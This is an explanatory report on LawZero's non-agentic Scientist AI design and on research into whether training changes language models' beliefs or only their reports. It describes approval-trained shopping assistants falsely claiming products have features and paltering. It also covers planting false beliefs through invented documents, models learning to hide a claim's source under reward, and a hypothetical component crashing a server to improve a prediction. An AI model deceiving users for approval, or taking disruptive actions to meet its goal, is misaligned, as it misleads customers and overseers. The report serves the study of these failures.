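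Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. They argue that a classifier trained in the usual way has no such preference, but one whose training gives double weight to one answer does. For example, if an event happens 30% of the time and training counts each occurrence twice, the classifier will estimate its probability as 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. Giving double weight to a question, however, doesn't change its best answer. They rely on this difference when they require training to give enough weight to questions about possible harm. But if capacity is limited, the weight on one question can still affect the answers to others, as in the traffic app example.

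People write with goals, so a system that learns to imitate human text may also learn to imitate the pursuit of goals. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which converts most text into records of who said what. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would tend to repeat the claims, whereas Scientist AI would treat them as evidence about the people who made them and estimate separately whether they are true.

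The other main safeguard is consequence invariance, meaning training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. Developers train it on a fixed set of data and may add later events only as ordinary records for a future training run. They also can't choose between versions by how accurate each proved after release. That rule would exclude the population-based training that led Krueger's learners to manipulate their own data. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer, including a self-fulfilling one, when asked what would happen if it gave that answer.

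### Who chooses the experiments?

A system with no preferences has no reason to prefer knowing more, and Fornasiere and colleagues accept this. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages their predictions and does not look for an experiment to decide between them.

But Bengio and colleagues also claim that researchers can use its probabilities to design experiments without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. One standard way is to calculate how many bits of uncertainty about which theory is true each experiment is expected to remove. If theories A and B are equally likely, settling the question would remove 1 bit.

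| | Chance of a positive result if A is true | Chance if B is true | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Experiment 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |

The predictor supplies the four probabilities, and a person or a short program can use them to calculate the expected information. It doesn't depend on which theory anyone hopes is true, but it also doesn't reflect whether the theories matter, what an experiment costs or whether it could kill someone. Weighing these factors requires goals, and LawZero wants those goals to be in a part of the system that people can inspect.

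LawZero calls this part the scaffold. Before releasing an answer, it has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the risk of outcomes the designers have marked as harmful. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. The scaffold therefore returns no prediction. The system as a whole does act on the goal of avoiding harmful outcomes, but that goal is outside the part that forms beliefs.

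The scaffold could also search databases or run code, but according to Bengio and colleagues, it may do so only to reduce the error on the question it already has. They say that success for any component that learns to choose these actions should mean better predictions. Fixing the question in advance prevents the component from drifting towards easy questions, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would. But a component that can run code might still find that crashing a server is the surest way to predict whether it will fail tonight. They forbid training the predictor on feedback that would reward this, and leave the design of a full agent for later work.

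### What LawZero has proved and built

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the risk of a given harm above a set threshold even after the scaffold has filtered them. The proof groups predictors into bands with similar training errors, and shows that at every stage of training:

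chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. Bengio and colleagues say neither number can be calculated directly in practice. If training always led to a dangerous predictor, C could be a trillion in this example and the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on their arguments that both numbers are small.

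They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it has to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors would make all 10,000.

The paper calls this an illustration and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the mistakes are treated as independent. If one misconception, such as the belief that flattery never harms anyone, caused all the mistakes, the share would be 1 in 100. Neural networks apply what they learn in one case to similar cases, so their mistakes are often related. The paper's appendix accepts that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors follow patterns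 that many predictors share.

The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing harm, so it would increase the share of dangerous predictors only by accident. A toy example shows how much consequence invariance rules out. A counter moves up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor gives an upward move a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, that becomes the actual probability. A formal version of consequence invariance requires the predictor to treat up and down as mirror images, so if it pushes the counter up at −3, it must push it down equally hard at 3. It therefore can't steer the counter towards 5 from both sides, but it can still steer it towards 0.

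The theorem also doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. Bengio and colleagues note that their accuracy results hold only in the limit of plentiful data and computing power. They describe what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

Much of the system still has to be built. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. LawZero has also published an experiment in which existing language models detected noise that researchers had added to their internal activity. The result is relevant to whether a model could tell it was in training, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

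### Do tools become agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete systems that only answer questions. He argued that agents have a commercial advantage because they can act at once, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its answer. He also argued that agents should be better at learning, because the methods that train a system to act can also train it to choose which data to study, how long to think, when to look something up and even how to redesign its own network. A system that can't make these choices has to rely on someone else to make them, usually more slowly and less well.

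Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to learn something. Suppose a drug's lowest toxic dose is one of 1,024 possible doses. Ten tests are enough to find it if each one halves the remaining range, but ten tests at random doses would leave about 170 possibilities on average. Scientist AI would learn only from tests that other people had run. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling for systems that gather new evidence and revise their own models. They add that scientific predictions typically need testing by experiment because the underlying mechanisms are only partly known.

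The halving method's choice of tests doesn't depend on which dose anyone wants to be toxic, though, so it would be the same for a drug company and its competitor. This part of Gwern's argument shows that a good learner needs to make choices, but it can make them for the sake of accuracy alone. The commercial part is harder to answer. A company that sells an agent will want it to study whatever improves its results, and the simplest way to do that is to train the agent's choice of data on the same reward as its actions. The reward would then influence what the agent learns about, which could lead to the same biases as in the charity and courier robot examples.

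People already divide agency between parties. An executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died, and a management consultant makes plans for a company whose goals they needn't share. A homeowner who doesn't want to steal anything can still work out how a burglar would get in, so planning for a goal doesn't require having it. If goals, knowledge, planning and the power to act are separable, developers could test and restrict each one on its own.

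Dividing an agent into epistemic and instrumental parts has drawbacks. What the agent needs to know depends on what it is trying to do, and getting that information often requires a plan. The parts therefore have to keep passing information to each other. An agent whose parts developed together may outperform one assembled from separate parts.

Scientist AI is also easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could do this by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI check for harm, and say this guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. If Gwern is right that agents learn faster, that condition will be hardest to meet when the guarded system is an agent that chooses its own data.

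## Do language models keep their beliefs apart from what they are trained to do?

Developers don't set aside part of a language model for beliefs. They train the model in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and only its prediction errors change it. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to turn this base model into an assistant. The rewards may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. Both stages usually adjust the same numbers in the network, so a reward can change what the model learned by predicting, as it could in Ned's brain.

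Pretraining isn't a pure epistemic layer either, because it trains a model to predict text rather than events. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" describe the same event. A model divides its probability between them partly according to how often people use each wording, so the probability it gives to either one isn't its probability that the coin landed on heads.

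Suppose a shop's AI assistant is uncertain whether a phone supports 5G, but after training on customers' ratings it starts telling them that the phone does. The training may have changed the assistant's belief, so that it now assigns 5G a high probability. It may have changed only the assistant's report, leaving that probability no higher than before. Or it may have changed the assistant's reasoning, so that it starts from the answer customers like and looks for support, such as the fact that many phones at that price have 5G. Customers would hear the same sales pitch in all three cases, but if only the report has changed, the assistant's accurate estimate can still be recovered.

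### Sixteen questions about one case

This question only makes sense if the model has something like a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models by asking 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

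Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came with stated payoffs. For example, one bet won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise, so it was worth taking if the probability was above one-third. Other questions put the same choice in different words, either by saying a missed case was twice as bad as an unnecessary test or by giving the one-third threshold directly.

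Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief, z, for each case and used it to predict the answers. One version of their formula for decisions is:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

Here t is the probability at which the payoffs make acting worthwhile, and α and β are constants fitted to the model's behaviour on other cases. If α is 0, β is 3 and the model's belief is 0.2, the model will accept the 2-to-1 bet 11% of the time and a 9-to-1 bet 92% of the time, because the payoffs change its decision without changing its belief.

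For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, and one inferred from the decisions predicted the stated probabilities. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Representing the belief with two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula to two domains and two ways of describing the payoffs, and it still worked on a third domain and a third way of describing them.

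Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs. In the best models this difference largely disappeared, and a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

This is good evidence that capable models can separate a belief from the payoffs in a prompt. Many combinations of beliefs and goals can fit the same choices, but the experiment avoids this problem because the prompt states the payoffs and the model's stated probability sets the scale for z. However, the experiment didn't vary what the models were rewarded for in training. If training had made a model too hopeful in all 16 answers, that bias would have shown up in the test as a hopeful belief.

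### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

A model can also pass this test with answers that don't quite fit together. The main version of the formula gives each question its own constants, so a model that was always too willing to bet would still be predictable. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for one such mismatch by asking 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as someone taking an exam. In one conversation the model estimated the chance of success, and in another the chance of failure. The score is:

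skew = S − (100 − F)

S and F are the stated percentage chances of success and failure. Fourteen models had a positive average skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. The two with a negative skew, which they call pessimistic, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

Those names are misleading. The formula equals S + F − 100, so it measures how far the sum of the two answers exceeds 100%. The table applies it to some possible answers.

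| How the model answers | Success | Failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Consistently, but far too hopefully | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Raises whichever outcome the question names | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Avoids high estimates of failure | 70 | 15 | −15 |

The second model could be very wrong and still score 0, because the situations have no known true probabilities and so the test can detect inconsistency but not error. The last row uses the opening example from Cho and Koshiyama's paper, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call those answers hopeful, but the formula classes them as pessimistic.

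The individual results have the same problem. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average probability of about 57% and failure about 56%, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflating both rather than as optimism. Claude Sonnet gave them about 43% and 49%. A model that slightly favours whatever a question mentions would have a positive skew even if it had no preference for good outcomes. Testing this would require pairs of neutral outcomes, like the neutral events Burton and colleagues used to test human optimism.

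Skew is also weak evidence that a model wants anything. The questions were about other people, and the models gained nothing from either outcome. Changing the subject from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" changed the two tested models' results by less than 2 points. The skew vanished when the text stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. In a small pilot, seven models rated how strongly they recommended acting or not acting, and six had a negative skew. A general tendency to expect good outcomes would not easily explain that reversal.

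Comparing base and chat models is more informative because the two versions share their pretraining. Post-training lowered the skew in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Post-training therefore affects how models state probabilities, and different developers' methods can change the skew in opposite directions.

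Neither an upward nor a downward shift in skew is reliably an improvement. Post-training moved the average skew closer to zero in four of the nine pairs and further from it in five. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, which is almost consistent on average, but Qwen3-4B went from +0.4 to −15.5. Two of the larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so their starting points are less certain. Because the test uses only the numbers the models state, it can't show whether post-training changed their beliefs or the way they report them.

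### Training for approval

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where a false answer can obviously help to earn the reward. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech indifferent to the truth. The paper compares shopping assistants before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. The assistants had a record of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. The table shows how often an assistant based on Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

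| What the assistant's record said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating. The assistant made the false claim two-thirds of the time even when its record plainly contradicted the claim, whereas Kunda's account of motivated reasoning implies that distortion should occur mainly where the evidence is ambiguous.

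To find out whether the assistant believed its claims, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Their "bullshit index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and the claims. It is near 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs, and near 0 if they consistently match or contradict them. Training raised the index by about 0.29. They conclude that the assistant had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

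This suggests that training changed what the assistant reported rather than what it believed. But the multiple-choice answer is also a report, in a format that the training may have affected less. If the assistant had learned to please customers only in conversation, its answers in the two formats would differ regardless of which was closer to a belief. The safest reading is that the model still contained information about the feature, but that information no longer controlled what it told customers.

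After training, the estimated harm to customers from each of the assistant's paltering answers also nearly doubled. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A check that looked only for false statements would miss this change in what the assistant says.

### Does the model still represent the truth?

Researchers can look for a model's beliefs inside its network instead of asking the model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, recorded the internal activity of Llama and Mistral models as they read simple true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. Subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction that researchers can use to classify new statements as true or false.

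The direction from a base model worked almost as well in its post-trained version as the direction found in that version itself. On statements about cities, the base model's direction was right 95.9% of the time in the Llama chat model, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own. The two differed by at most 4 percentage points on each of six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the chat model's activity could also switch its answer from "false" to "true".

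By contrast, post-training had changed the direction associated with refusing requests. Adding the Llama chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Post-training can therefore change a model's behaviour greatly without moving its representation of simple facts. However, training presumably rarely rewarded these models for getting a city's location wrong, so the result doesn't show that the representation would survive training that rewarded false answers.

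The direction could also stay the same while a claim moved from the false side to the true side. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused such changes. They trained a Llama model on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then tested whether the model would use the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, defend it when challenged, and represent it internally as true.

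The trained model often did all three. It used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and kept using it when another model pointed out contradictions. A classifier trained to recognise true statements from the network's activity usually classed the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. The model's beliefs seem to have changed, though the training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

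Simply stating the false claim in a model's instructions had a shallower effect. The model used the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Yet the standard classifier also labeled these claims as true. An internal measurement can therefore reflect what the model is assuming for the moment, so researchers also need to test whether the claim survives questioning.

Slocum's team planted the beliefs by changing the text that the model learned to predict, much as a planner might forge a bank statement, so these beliefs are not wishful thinking. Even a predictor trained only for accuracy is vulnerable to someone who controls its data.

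### Reasoning from a fixed conclusion

Some models will argue for a conclusion they have been given. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B to accept any claim in a marked part of its instructions. On simple questions about new false claims, the model acted on the claim without citing the instructions 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on documents about 10,000 other claims. In some answers, the model also invented authorities to support the claim and dismissed the true account as outdated.

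Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by translating the network's internal activity into words and counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model read a false claim, but hardly at all in the trained model. They then rewarded the model for acting on the claims without naming the instructions as their source. This raised its scores on many tests, but they warn that it also made those scores harder to trust, because a model can learn to hide the source without believing the claim. The count of disbelief terms was not part of the reward and stayed low, so it is better evidence than the scores, though a model with a low count might still lack a stable belief. This model was easier to argue out of a claim than models that had learned the same claim from thousands of documents.

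Thinking for longer may not help a model that starts reasoning from a planted belief. Slocum and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to think critically about its planted beliefs and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one case the model noted that 350°F is the common advice and still decided on 450°F. Models rarely reversed a view they had reached early in their reasoning.

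But a model's conclusion isn't always fixed before it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models each write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variation in each model's 25 answers. If the conclusion had been fixed in advance, answers that followed different pieces of reasoning should have been about as close together as answers that followed the same piece. The reasoning, or at least its opening, therefore helped to determine the belief. The experiment doesn't test whether a reward would teach a model to write convenient openings.

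### Rewarding honest confidence

Reward can also push a model's reports towards the truth. The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a lucky guess worth as much as a confident answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and used the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

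Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p² − (p − q)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. For an answer that is 60% likely to be correct, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 if it states a confidence of 1.

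Some proper scoring rules would fail here, because the model controls the event it is forecasting. Suppose the reward used a logarithmic score instead of squared error. An answer that was certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The model would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Squared error avoids this because its penalty is never large enough to outweigh the reward for an answer that is more likely to be correct.

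Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
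| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on new tasks. Rewarding both correctness and calibration nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task and roughly halved it on new tasks, with little or no loss of accuracy. The base model's calibration error was also large, so pretraining alone had not taught it to state its confidence accurately.

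Another measurement suggests that much of the improvement was in how confidence was reported. On the trained task, the stated confidence of the model rewarded only for correctness scored 0.50 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, the same as chance. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers scored 0.72, so the network contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence didn't reflect. The calibrated model's stated confidence scored 0.69.

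Later work has extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which reward schemes a model can't exploit. All of this depends on someone knowing the right answers. A customer's rating doesn't provide that check, because the customer gives it before using the phone.

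### Learning to be incapable

Training can also change what a model says it knows without addressing the facts themselves. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one of six beliefs about the self, including being incapable, worthless or lovable. The training used no rewards and only made the models more likely to produce such reactions.

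The models then answered a questionnaire about other things, such as how to cope with a problem or why an event had happened, by choosing from six replies. Before training, they picked the reply matching a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training on that belief raised this rate by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

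Wu and colleagues also gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as an option. Models trained to sound incapable chose it more often than models trained to sound capable, and 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. Without the option, both answered about the same number correctly. What the models trained to sound incapable had learned about themselves changed what they reported, though their knowledge was intact.

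Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses. Because a model might prefer certain replies whatever the situation, they subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B then fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. The model may have learned a general habit of sounding incapable more than a judgement about its abilities, but either could lead it to deny knowing an answer it would otherwise have given correctly.
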